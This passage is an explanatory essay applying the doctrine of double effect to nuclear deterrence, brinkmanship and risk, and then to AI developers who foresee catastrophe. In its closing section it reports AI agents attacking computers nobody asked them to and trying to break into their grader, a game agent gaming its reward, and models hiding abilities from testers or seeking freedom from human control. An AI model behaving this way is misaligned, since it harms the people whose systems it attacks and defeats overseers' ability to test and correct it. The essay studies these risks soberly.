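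Johnson disagreed about what was at stake. He thought Walzer and the three authors were really arguing about whether noncombatant immunity is absolute, which seems right. Someone can hold that a soldier may not kill one child to save five and still think the rule may be broken when a whole people faces extermination. This view is not consequentialist, because consequences override the rule only beyond a very high threshold. It is difficult to say where that threshold lies, and Walzer seems to have put it much lower for deterrence than for the bombing of Germany.

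Johnson's reason for denying that immunity is absolute was historical. He argued that the authors conflated two rules. One is the command in Exodus not to slay the innocent and righteous, which he accepted as an absolute religious principle. The other is noncombatant immunity, which developed over centuries, partly for practical reasons unrelated to religion. This distinction may matter for a munitions worker, whose status has always been disputed. It matters less for a threat against a city, because the city's small children are innocent under either rule.

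The non-absolutist form of double effect, which Quinn defended, offers another way to reject the authors' conclusion. On this view, a countercity threat could be justified only if it prevented a much greater evil, not just slightly more deaths than it risked, and only if no less objectionable threat would suffice. Kenny's question therefore matters to non-absolutists too, since they have no reason to accept a threat to the enemy's children if a threat to its forces and leaders would deter equally well.

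Some Catholic critics wanted to keep the ban on killing innocent people absolute and make an exception only for threats. *Crisis* quotes the Jesuit John Langan, who thought that nuclear weapons had created a new situation in which the ban on threatening innocent life might allow exceptions, because the threat was meant to protect the innocent. The reviewer also suggested that deterrence involves a hierarchy of intentions, with preventing war as the central one. This may be true, but the government still intends to retaliate if that intention is its means of preventing war. Langan's proposal is more promising because he admits that the intention exists. Like Kavka, however, he has to accept that if deterrence fails, people whom the government trained to fire must refuse.

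### The argument after the Cold War

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 renewed interest in the question. Tollefsen (2022), in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, defended Finnis, Boyle and Grisez and agreed that if deterrence involves an intention to kill noncombatants, the only moral response is immediate disarmament. He extended their argument to nuclear reprisals in which all the civilian deaths would be side effects. Radiation would still kill and injure people and damage the land for future generations. He thought harm on this scale would be disproportionate, so it was wrong to accept it even conditionally.

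This version requires every strike that supports the deterrent to be disproportionate, but it does not require that governments intend to kill civilians. Tollefsen himself allowed that tactical nuclear weapons, by which he meant smaller weapons for use against military forces, might have a place in a permissible deterrent. His point about radiation applies less strongly to them, especially if they explode high enough to produce little fallout.

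Tollefsen noted that the three authors had judged only the American deterrent of their own time. He thought it clear that the West had not abandoned that kind of deterrent, because people still feared that Russian nuclear use in Ukraine would lead to Western reprisals and escalation. That fear is not strong evidence, since a Western reprisal might be aimed at Russian forces or might not be nuclear at all. It is also harder now than in 1987 to show that the United States threatens cities, because its officials have since promised that all their nuclear plans will comply with the ban on targeting civilians. Sagan doubts that Russian and Chinese plans meet that standard.

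In 2017 Pope Francis went further than his predecessors by condemning the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them. Tollefsen pointed out that the pope did not endorse the three authors' argument and that his reasons seemed more practical, since he mentioned the risk of an accidental explosion. The step from "never intentionally kill the innocent" to "never possess nuclear weapons" therefore still needs a defence.

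Tollefsen was uneasy about the implications of his argument. He believed that states must protect the innocent and deter aggressors, but a state that gives up its nuclear weapons seems to leave itself at the mercy of any aggressor that keeps them. Sagan opposes unilateral disarmament and wants governments to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. He argues that countries with strong conventional forces could still punish a state that secretly built a bomb in such a world. But the threat of conventional punishment would give little protection to a country that disarmed while its enemies kept large nuclear arsenals, and Finnis, Boyle and Grisez believed the West was obliged to disarm even under those conditions.

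## Does double effect apply to a risk of catastrophe rather than a certain harm?

A government might satisfy every rule about intentions and still start a nuclear war by accident. Its radar may show an attack that is not happening, or a frightened officer may misread an order. Governments that rely on deterrence foresee this danger and do not want it, so accidental war looks like a side effect of keeping the peace. But the standard cases of double effect involve harms that the agent expects to happen. The tactical bomber knows that people near the factory will die, whereas a government with nuclear weapons knows only that an accident may happen one day.

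### What changes when a harm is only possible

The proportionality condition can take account of uncertainty, and McMahan includes probabilities in his statement of it. A 1 per cent chance of killing a thousand people is therefore easier to justify than the certainty of killing them, though it may still be disproportionate.

It is harder to apply the condition that the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. In the factory raid, the good and bad effects happen together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke pointed out that in other cases they are "incompatible outcomes". A parent who throws a child out of a burning building may save the child's life or end it, but cannot do both. Similarly, if an accident starts a nuclear war, the peace the weapons were meant to protect is over, so the war cannot be the means of protecting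 it.

This makes the condition too easy to satisfy. A government that deliberately created a danger of accidental war to frighten its enemy would also satisfy it, because an actual war would ruin its plan too. To distinguish this government from one that merely tolerates the danger, we have to ask what part the *risk* plays in each plan.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how a false alarm, a mechanical failure, panic or a misreading of the enemy's intentions might start an unintended war. These dangers probably grow in a crisis, when each side puts its forces on alert and fears that the other may strike first. Schelling thought that governments should generally keep these dangers as small as possible.

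Schelling also noticed that the danger of an accident can deter. Suppose Soviet leaders saw that every aggressive move put American forces on alert and made an accident more likely. They would have a reason to hold back even if they were sure that no American president would choose an all-out war. He wrote that this threat could be a by-product of precautions that the United States had strong reasons to take anyway. The risk would then be a side effect, because the government would put its forces on alert to protect them from a surprise attack even if alerts were safe. It would benefit from the enemy's fear of an accident, as Ramsey's government benefits from the fear of collateral deaths, without needing the danger to exist.

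In what Schelling called a *threat that leaves something to chance*, a government deliberately uses the risk of war to make its threat credible. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, he will not be believed. But if he rocks the boat so that it may tip over, the companion has a reason to row, and the man never has to decide to drown anyone. Schelling defined *brinkmanship* as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", where the government creating the risk does not completely control it.

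The ideal device, he wrote, would be a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war. The box runs until the Russians meet the owner's demands, and the owner cannot stop it. The probability must be low because the owner shares the danger and the Russians need time to comply. At 1 per cent a week, the chance of war would reach about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year.

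Schelling thought that some real military operations worked like this box. He believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. He also suggested that a side in danger of losing a limited war might try to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero.

If an engineer offered both kinds of government a system that made accidental war impossible, the government that only wants to protect its forces should install it at once. The system would be useless or worse for the government practising brinkmanship, because that government uses the risk of accidental war as a means of making its opponent give way.

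Actual governments may have both motives. A government might keep bombers in the air during a crisis both to protect them from a surprise attack and to alarm the enemy. If it learned that the bombers would be just as safe on the ground but kept them flying because the flights were dangerous, it would be using the risk as a means of alarming the enemy.

### Is intending a risk as bad as intending the harm?

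The man rocking the boat does not intend anyone to drown. His plan fails if the boat tips over, whereas the terror bomber's plan depends on what his bombs do to civilians. Similarly, a government that practises brinkmanship need not intend to massacre anyone if the enemy refuses its demands. Kavka claims that the owner of an automatic retaliation machine intends only to risk a massacre. That claim is more convincing when applied to Schelling's box, which may never go off even if the enemy refuses every demand.

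Even so, intending a risk can be very wrong, for example when the risk is high. Setting up a box with a 99 per cent chance of starting a war on its first day is hardly better than deciding to start one.

Another reason is that the plan may use people who have no part in the dispute. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. Suppose the driver's young daughter is asleep in the back. If the hitchhiker gives in because he fears for his own life, the danger to her is a side effect, though a serious one. But if he does not mind dying and gives in only to save the child, the driver's plan works by endangering her. This is close to what Quinn called direct agency, even though the driver desperately wants her to survive.

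Brinkmanship uses civilians as a means to the extent that the enemy's leaders give in because they fear for their people. If the leaders fear only for themselves, the danger to everyone else adds nothing to the pressure on them. That danger is then a side effect, which the government creating it still has to justify.

The size of a risk may also affect how badly an agent treats someone who dies as a result. Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* that, other things equal, killing an innocent person is worse if the killing was riskier, because it shows greater disrespect for the victim and does more to undermine the victim's security. On this view, if an accidental war broke out, a government that had knowingly run a 10 per cent risk of it would have wronged the dead more than one that had reduced the risk to 0.1 per cent, even though neither would have intended the deaths.

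Someone who accepts the non-absolutist form of double effect can say that using a risk as a means needs a stronger justification than accepting the same risk as a side effect, but a weaker one than intending people's deaths. An absolutist might want to forbid any intention to put innocent people at risk. This ban may be too broad, because it might also forbid risky attempts to save people.

### Risky rescues

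Suppose a patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 20 per cent chance of dying with one. A surgeon would normally be right to operate if the patient agreed. Uniacke and other defenders of double effect explain this by saying that the surgeon foresees that the patient may die but does not intend her death.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect objects that this argument is incomplete. The argument contrasts the surgeon with someone who wants the patient dead out of malice, whereas double effect is supposed to distinguish side effects from means. The argument also confuses intending a death with intending to impose a risk of death. The surgeon does not intend to kill the patient, but he chooses the operation because it replaces a 90 per cent risk of death with a 20 per cent risk, so imposing the smaller risk is his means of saving her.

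The surgeon intends to perform an operation he knows is dangerous, but it is less clear that he intends the danger. If a new technique removed the remaining 20 per cent risk, he would gladly use it, and his plan would work better. By contrast, a safer boat would not serve the purpose of the man in the rowing boat. By this test, the risk of the operation is a side effect of treating the disease, so Uniacke can keep her description.

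Still, the encyclopedia's main conclusion seems right, because double effect does little to justify the operation. Under Quinn's definition, the surgeon's act is direct agency and would need an especially strong justification, yet few people find ordinary surgery suspect for this reason. The operation is justified mainly because the patient has agreed to it and it raises her own chance of survival from 10 to 80 per cent.

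The entry's other example shows more clearly that agreement matters. A soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his companions. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that if someone else had pushed him onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him. The explosion and the number of lives saved could be the same in both cases, but only the soldier who jumps has chosen to sacrifice himself.

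A defender of deterrence might compare it to surgery, since a government accepts a small risk of accidental war to remove a larger risk of attack. The comparison works best for citizens who face both risks, but it fails for people in a neutral country that nobody was going to attack. If fallout from an accidental war could reach them, they are more like someone a surgeon endangers to cure another patient.

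### Absolute bans and uncertain acts

Absolutists have a further problem with risk, because people do not always know whether an act would break an absolute rule. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked what an absolutist should do in such cases.

A rule against killing innocent people would forbid too much if it ruled out every act that might kill one, since we can hardly ever be certain that an act won't. If it ruled out only acts that a person was completely certain would kill someone innocent, it would almost never apply. The remaining option is to set a threshold, such as forbidding any act with a 5 per cent or greater chance of killing an innocent person. But the figure seems arbitrary, and any figure causes problems when people perform more than one risky act.

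Jackson and Smith's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes, involves two skiers on separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save a group is to shoot the skier above it. The rescuer believes that he may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but may never kill one who has no idea of the danger. Suppose that each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being unaware, and that the two chances are independent:

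- Chance that both skiers are acting on purpose: 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16 per cent
- Chance that at least one is unaware: 100 − 92.16 = 7.84 per cent

The rescuer may shoot either skier, because the risk of killing an innocent person is 4 per cent, which is below the threshold. But shooting both carries a 7.84 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, which is above it. If he may shoot both with two bullets, he should surely also be allowed to shoot both with one, if he is a good enough shot. Yet the single shot would be one act with a risk above the threshold.

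By Anscombe's definition, even the unaware skier is harming people and so is not innocent. But the problem does not depend on the skier example. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, uses criminal trials instead, because hardly anyone thinks it right to punish a person for someone else's crime.

Huemer argues that double effect does not avoid the problem of uncertainty. People usually know what they intend even when they do not know what will happen, so a pilot can be sure that he does not intend to kill the civilians near a factory. But Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions and, more importantly, that they can intend to kill someone without knowing whether he is innocent. Terror bombers might say that they did not intend to kill *innocent* people, since frightening the enemy would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier.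 Defenders of double effect would reject this excuse because the bombers had good reason to think that the residents were innocent. These defenders then have to decide how likely a person's innocence must be before intentionally attacking him is absolutely forbidden.

A purely accidental missile launch does not raise this problem, because nobody intends to kill anyone. But a deterrent may also carry a risk that leaders will later choose to commit a massacre. Kavka's assumption about high stakes allows only a *small* risk. Suppose that he meant less than 5 per cent, and that a government has a 1 per cent chance each year of ordering a massacre. The risk from keeping its weapons for another year is well below the limit, but over six years the risk is about 5.9 per cent. The rule would therefore let the government keep its deterrent indefinitely by renewing it every year, but forbid it to commit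 to six years at once. McMahan's principle about risking wrongdoing is less vulnerable to this inconsistency because it does not make the ban absolute.

### Replies to Jackson and Smith

Absolutists could apply the threshold to a series of acts taken together. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any system of criminal courts, because even if each conviction had only a tiny chance of being mistaken, some of the people convicted in millions of trials would almost certainly be innocent. If the threshold applied to each person's record instead, a juror who had already helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need stronger evidence to convict in the next trial. It would be absurd for a defendant's fate to depend on which other trials the jurors had served in.

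Another proposal is to limit the risk to each person separately. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither has more than a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. Huemer tests this proposal with a 10 per cent limit and a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a noncombatant, or have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. The shot exceeds the limit, but the missile does not, because each resident has only a 10 per cent chance of dying. A rule that permits the missile but forbids the shot is plainly wrong. The example also shows why spreading the danger over more people cannot by itself make a nuclear deterrent acceptable.

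A more promising idea is to ignore very small risks, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why absolutists may need it. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of one is infinitely bad too. A doctor choosing between three cures with a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient would then have no reason to prefer the safest.

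In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) used the idea of negligible risks to argue that strict moral priorities can still guide risky choices. Martin Smith develops this approach by proposing that a risk may be negligible because the outcome would be very *abnormal*, not because it is improbable. If it would be highly abnormal for one false alarm to lead to war, it may be no less abnormal for at least one of ten to do so. Small risks would then not add up to a large one the way probabilities do.

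This may suit everyday activities, but it seems dangerous for nuclear weapons. Even if each failure would be abnormal, a government that keeps thousands of warheads for decades has reason to care how many opportunities for failure there are. Schelling also thought that faulty information, misunderstanding and panic were part of how even orderly governments make decisions, so an accidental war may be less abnormal than leaders like to think.

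Absolutists can also treat killing as a wrong with a very large but finite weight. The encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty gives an example in which killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many are saved. It is then always wrong to kill an innocent person for certain, but permissible to run a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one if enough lives are at stake. The drawback is that additional lives count for less as the total approaches 100. Saving two hundred million people from a nuclear war might count for hardly more than saving one hundred million, which is hard to accept.

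Huemer proposes giving up absolutism. If killing an innocent person has a great but limited weight, a 4 per cent chance of doing so has 4 per cent of that weight, and two such acts are acceptable together if their combined benefits are large enough. He thinks that justice and individual rights can still outweigh other considerations in all but extreme circumstances. This handles the case of the skiers well, but it leaves open how much weight a government should give to killing, so people could still disagree about whether a nuclear war is an extreme enough danger.

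### Consent and fair shares of risk

None of these rules takes account of who agreed to a risk or who benefits from it. According to the entry on double effect, a patient's consent is not naturally part of proportionality, which concerns the balance of harms and benefits. An operation that would greatly improve a patient's chances might still be wrong if she had refused it.

Governments cannot obtain everyone's consent to public risks. The entry on uncertainty points out that any new technology that causes pollution or accidents endangers people who have not agreed to it, and that every criminal justice system risks punishing the innocent. If anyone could veto such risks, governments could do very little.

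The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different requirement, that a person may be exposed to a risk only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Road traffic might meet this standard, because most of the people whom drivers endanger also benefit from the roads. A deterrent might meet it for the citizens it is meant to protect, if it makes them safer. It would be harder to justify to the enemy's citizens, as Dworkin argued about the Soviet child, and hardest to justify to people in neutral countries who gain nothing from it. Proportionality alone might permit endangering these people if the benefits to others were large enough.

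Contractualists, who think that moral rules must be impossible for anyone to reasonably reject, disagree about when to judge a risk. Some ask whether each person could reasonably reject it in advance. Most people accept that cycling to the shops to save half an hour slightly raises their risk of a fatal accident, so they might accept rules that let others impose similar risks on them. Others consider what eventually happens to each person. If millions of people take such risks, a few will almost certainly die for the minor convenience of the rest, which is hard to justify to those who die.

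Traffic accidents kill a few people while everyone else goes on benefiting from the roads, but a nuclear war could kill most of the people whom the deterrent was protecting. Those people would not have died for the convenience of a luckier majority, so the shared risk is easier to justify to them than its size might suggest, provided that it replaced a worse one. This justification does not apply to people in a neutral country, who faced the risk without the protection.

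People who face the same risks and benefits may still prefer different gambles. Some would accept a small chance of annihilation to avoid a larger chance of foreign rule, while others would not. Lara Buchak argues that anyone who makes a risky choice for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks the decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be. A government cannot follow Buchak's advice for every citizen when their attitudes conflict, and an election shows at most what a majority of the country's own voters want.

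Due care matters more when people cannot consent to a danger. A government that regards accidental war as a side effect can improve its warning systems and give its leaders more time to decide, even if the enemy then has less reason to fear an accident. A government that practises brinkmanship cannot do this without weakening its threat, because making those people safer also gives the enemy less to fear.

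## Can AI developers who foresee catastrophe without intending it appeal to double effect?

A government with nuclear weapons may accept some risk of accidental war because it believes the weapons keep the peace. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar choice. Their leaders warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe and say they do not want one, but they keep building it because they expect AI to do great good.

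Philosophers seem to have written very little about whether double effect can justify developing AI despite foreseeing catastrophe. Most work connecting the principle with AI is about decisions made by machines. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) translates it into formal logic, so that programmers can build systems that obey it or check whether an existing system does. A survey, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), also treats it as a rule for machines. Applying the four conditions to developers takes the principle beyond its usual cases, so any verdict is more tentative than one about bombing.

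### What developers hope for and fear

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The essay also lists dangers, including losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

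An incident earlier in 2026 had especially worried Amodei. A swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

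OpenAI has given similar warnings for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it promised to operate as if the risks were existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. In a November 2025 post, described in Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*, the company called the risks "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, without proven ways to control it. In September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two disasters to avoid: humans losing control of the future to AI, and one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else.

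People can lose control of an AI system that nobody built to do harm. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain that developers often train systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward may not capture what they care about. One system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. A far more capable system with a mistaken goal might come into conflict with people by seeking money, computing power or freedom from human control, which are useful for almost any goal. The three philosophers report little agreement about how likely this is.

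### Is the catastrophe an end or a means?

Double effect first requires that the act not be wrong in itself. Training a model is not an attack on anyone, so the developer seems to meet this condition. But "training a model", like "releasing bombs", can leave out morally important facts about the act. If a developer were nearly certain that its model would escape and kill people, "letting loose a killer" would also be a true description of the act, and by Anscombe's test the developer could not disown that description. At lower risks the description fits less well, and the question is whether the developer may take the risk.

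The agent must also not want the harm for its own sake. A few people may fail this condition. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* quotes the critic Émile Torres, who says that longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the far future, might involve replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species. A developer who hoped for that would be seeking the end of humanity. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Public statements cannot prove what anyone intends, but the companies' plans to cure patients and sell to customers also suggest that they do not want humanity to end, because those plans require people to be alive.

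The catastrophe is also not a means to the benefits, since a new medicine works whether or not some AI system later escapes human control. But as the case of accidental war showed, this test is too easy to pass, because a disaster that ruins a plan can never be a step in it. One also has to ask whether the developer needs the *risk*. If engineers found a way to keep the cures and remove the danger, Amodei could adopt it and lose nothing he says he wants.

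A critic might answer that the danger is too close to the benefit to count as a side effect. The developer certainly intends the model to be able to find flaws in software, and that skill can help a user repair them or break in. This resembles the closeness problem, but the explosion that the explorers use to move the man in the cave also kills him, whereas the model's skill harms nobody until a person misuses it or the system acts against its instructions. A developer who would welcome a model that could repair software but not attack it does not intend the attacks.

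So far the developer seems better placed than a government that threatens cities. The government needs crews who are ready to kill, and it sincerely intends a massacre if the enemy attacks. The developer's conditional intentions are harmless by comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Kenny's objection to deterrence would not apply here, because stopping would be right if the condition were met. But the promise protects people only if the company can recognize the evidence in time.

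### Foreseeable misuse

Some of the harm would come from people who use AI against a developer's wishes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* summarizes a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude while writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered others. After a test failed, the militants asked Claude what had gone wrong, but they never got the weapons to work.

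Anthropic did not intend any of this, but Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that developers of civilian AI are responsible for its use in conflict if they could reasonably have foreseen that use, even if they did not intend it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But developers can reduce or perhaps remove their responsibility by making the misuse less likely. Trusilo and Danks suggest testing what a system can do from several points of view, putting a digital watermark in the model, and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts.

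Defenders of double effect can accept all this, since they never claimed that people bear no responsibility for unintended harm. But the two approaches differ about a developer who avoids looking for dangers. Mangan's principle covers harm that a person foresees, while Trusilo and Danks also count harm he would have foreseen if he had looked. Their standard is better for AI, because under Mangan's a company could improve its moral position by cancelling its safety tests.

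### Danger as leverage

A developer loses much of the double-effect defence if it uses danger to put pressure on others. Suppose a company announces that it will skip safety testing until its rival leaves the race, and the rival's managers give in because an accident might kill them and everyone else. The company is then using a shared risk of disaster as a threat, like the person in Schelling's example who rocks a boat to make a fellow passenger row. Better testing would weaken the threat, so the company has a reason to refuse it.

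A company that skips the same tests to release its product sooner is different because it benefits from the time saved, not from the danger. The risk is a side effect, though skipping the tests may be just as reckless and kill just as many people. Altman seemed to have this temptation in mind when he wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

Governments are more likely than companies to want AI to frighten someone. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wanted to deny advanced chips to China and empower "good" actors to keep "bad" ones in check. A country that wants AI to detect and stop attacks can want it to be completely reliable. But if the country plans to deter its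 enemies by using AI to threaten their hospitals and water supplies, harm to civilians is part of the threat, and the plan faces the same objections as a countercity deterrent. If the country kept its systems poorly controlled so that enemies would fear an accident, it would be practising brinkmanship.

Developers can also gain from warning about AI's dangers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own interest. Even if those accusations were true, the company would only need people to believe in the danger, and they could believe in it without anyone being in danger. Exaggeration would be dishonest, but it would not use a risk of death as a means. By contrast, someone who let a deadly accident happen to frighten governments into regulating AI would be using the victims' deaths as a means, however many lives the new laws saved.

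### Is the risk proportionate?

Most developers therefore pass the conditions about intention, and the moral question is whether they have a good enough reason to run the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that they do not. He begins by imagining that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, and you would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car.

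Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet done when he wrote. He points out that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, that eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he puts at risk. He thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint.

The benefits differ too, as Häggström acknowledges. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital lay across the bridge, a 1 per cent risk might be worth taking for that passenger. People with incurable diseases may see AI in this way. But the jump also endangers the other people in the car, and the healthy ones have much less to gain from it. Similarly, the medicine AI might bring may not justify the gamble to a healthy child who would probably have lived for eighty years without it.

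The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term *Faust parameter* for the highest chance of human extinction that someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 per cent, partly because he hoped AI would save people from other dangers. Häggström does not state his own figure, but he thinks current risks are in double digits and far above what he would accept. He also notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent.

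Even a tiny risk is hard to ignore at this scale. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He is reluctant to rely on such calculations because philosophers dispute whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms. This worry largely disappears at the much higher percentages that Aaronson and Amodei mention.

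The limit also has to cover more than one product. If OpenAI accepts a 2 per cent risk for GPT-5, it could accept another 2 per cent for GPT-6, and its competitors could do the same. If the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would pass 50 per cent after thirty-five releases:

- Chance that all thirty-five are safe: 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty-five times, or about 49 per cent
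- Chance of at least one catastrophe: about 51 per cent

Jackson and Smith found this problem with thresholds for single acts. A sensible limit on AI risk would apply to the whole course of development, and each company would have to count the risks that the others add.

Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his November essay he argues that developers can make the risk very small through the right choices. This is consistent with his earlier estimate, since the danger can be large on the present course and small on a better one. But proportionality applies to the course a developer actually takes, so a developer cannot justify a careless course by citing the low risk of a careful one.

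A developer also has to know roughly how large the risk is. In 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, though their later report still recommended further work. Häggström found a similar recommendation in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for more research, and released the model.

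He gives three reasons to distrust the tests companies run before releasing a model. No set of tests can cover every situation the model will encounter. A capable model may hide its abilities during testing. And the testers themselves may be in danger, since they have to use the model before they know what it can do.

Developers have since changed some of their practices. Altman said in September 2026 that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on finished models. OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally. Both approaches respond to the third problem by moving the assessment earlier. They do less about models that hide their abilities, and a safety case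 still depends on the quality of its evidence.

Häggström asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, not for a veto for every person. OpenAI accepted much of this in 2023, when it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to arrange this. An American election would still give no vote to people in Bangladesh or Kenya, who would face the same catastrophe and might wait longer for the cures.

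### Going more slowly

Even a proportionate risk is wrong to run if the developer could get the same good more safely. The strongest evidence that developers could do so comes from Amodei, who believes that one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI behave as people intend.

Counting only lives, one can estimate how much safety would justify a year's delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a year's delay would cost about 60 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion, so the delay would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.75 percentage points:

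- 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 per cent

This overstates the case for speed, since no technology will prevent every death in its first year. A patient who dies during the delay still has a serious complaint, but so would everyone killed by a system whose makers rushed it.

The calculation assumes that the whole field slows down. A company that stops alone may give the world much less than a year of extra time. Due care, as Walzer describes it, still requires agents to make sacrifices to protect others, so it matters what the companies have given up.

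At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* also reports that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

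Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as his own company's.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated what these measures would achieve. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how quickly AI progress might speed up as machines do more of the research. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid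 progress. The model's assumptions are very uncertain, and the figures leave out whatever the reassigned staff achieve, but they suggest that a six-week training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities very little.

In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Walzer's limit on due care offers a partial defence, since he did not ask soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly doom their mission. But that limit does not excuse endangering other people if Anthropic's mission is to stay in business. If its mission is to reduce the danger from AI, Anthropic has to show that staying near the front reduces that danger more than pausing would.

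OpenAI's record is also mixed. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* says the company also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

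These sacrifices are evidence against the charge that the companies only talk about safety. Yet in early November ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. The companies also had a great deal to gain. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes acts against its own interests to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

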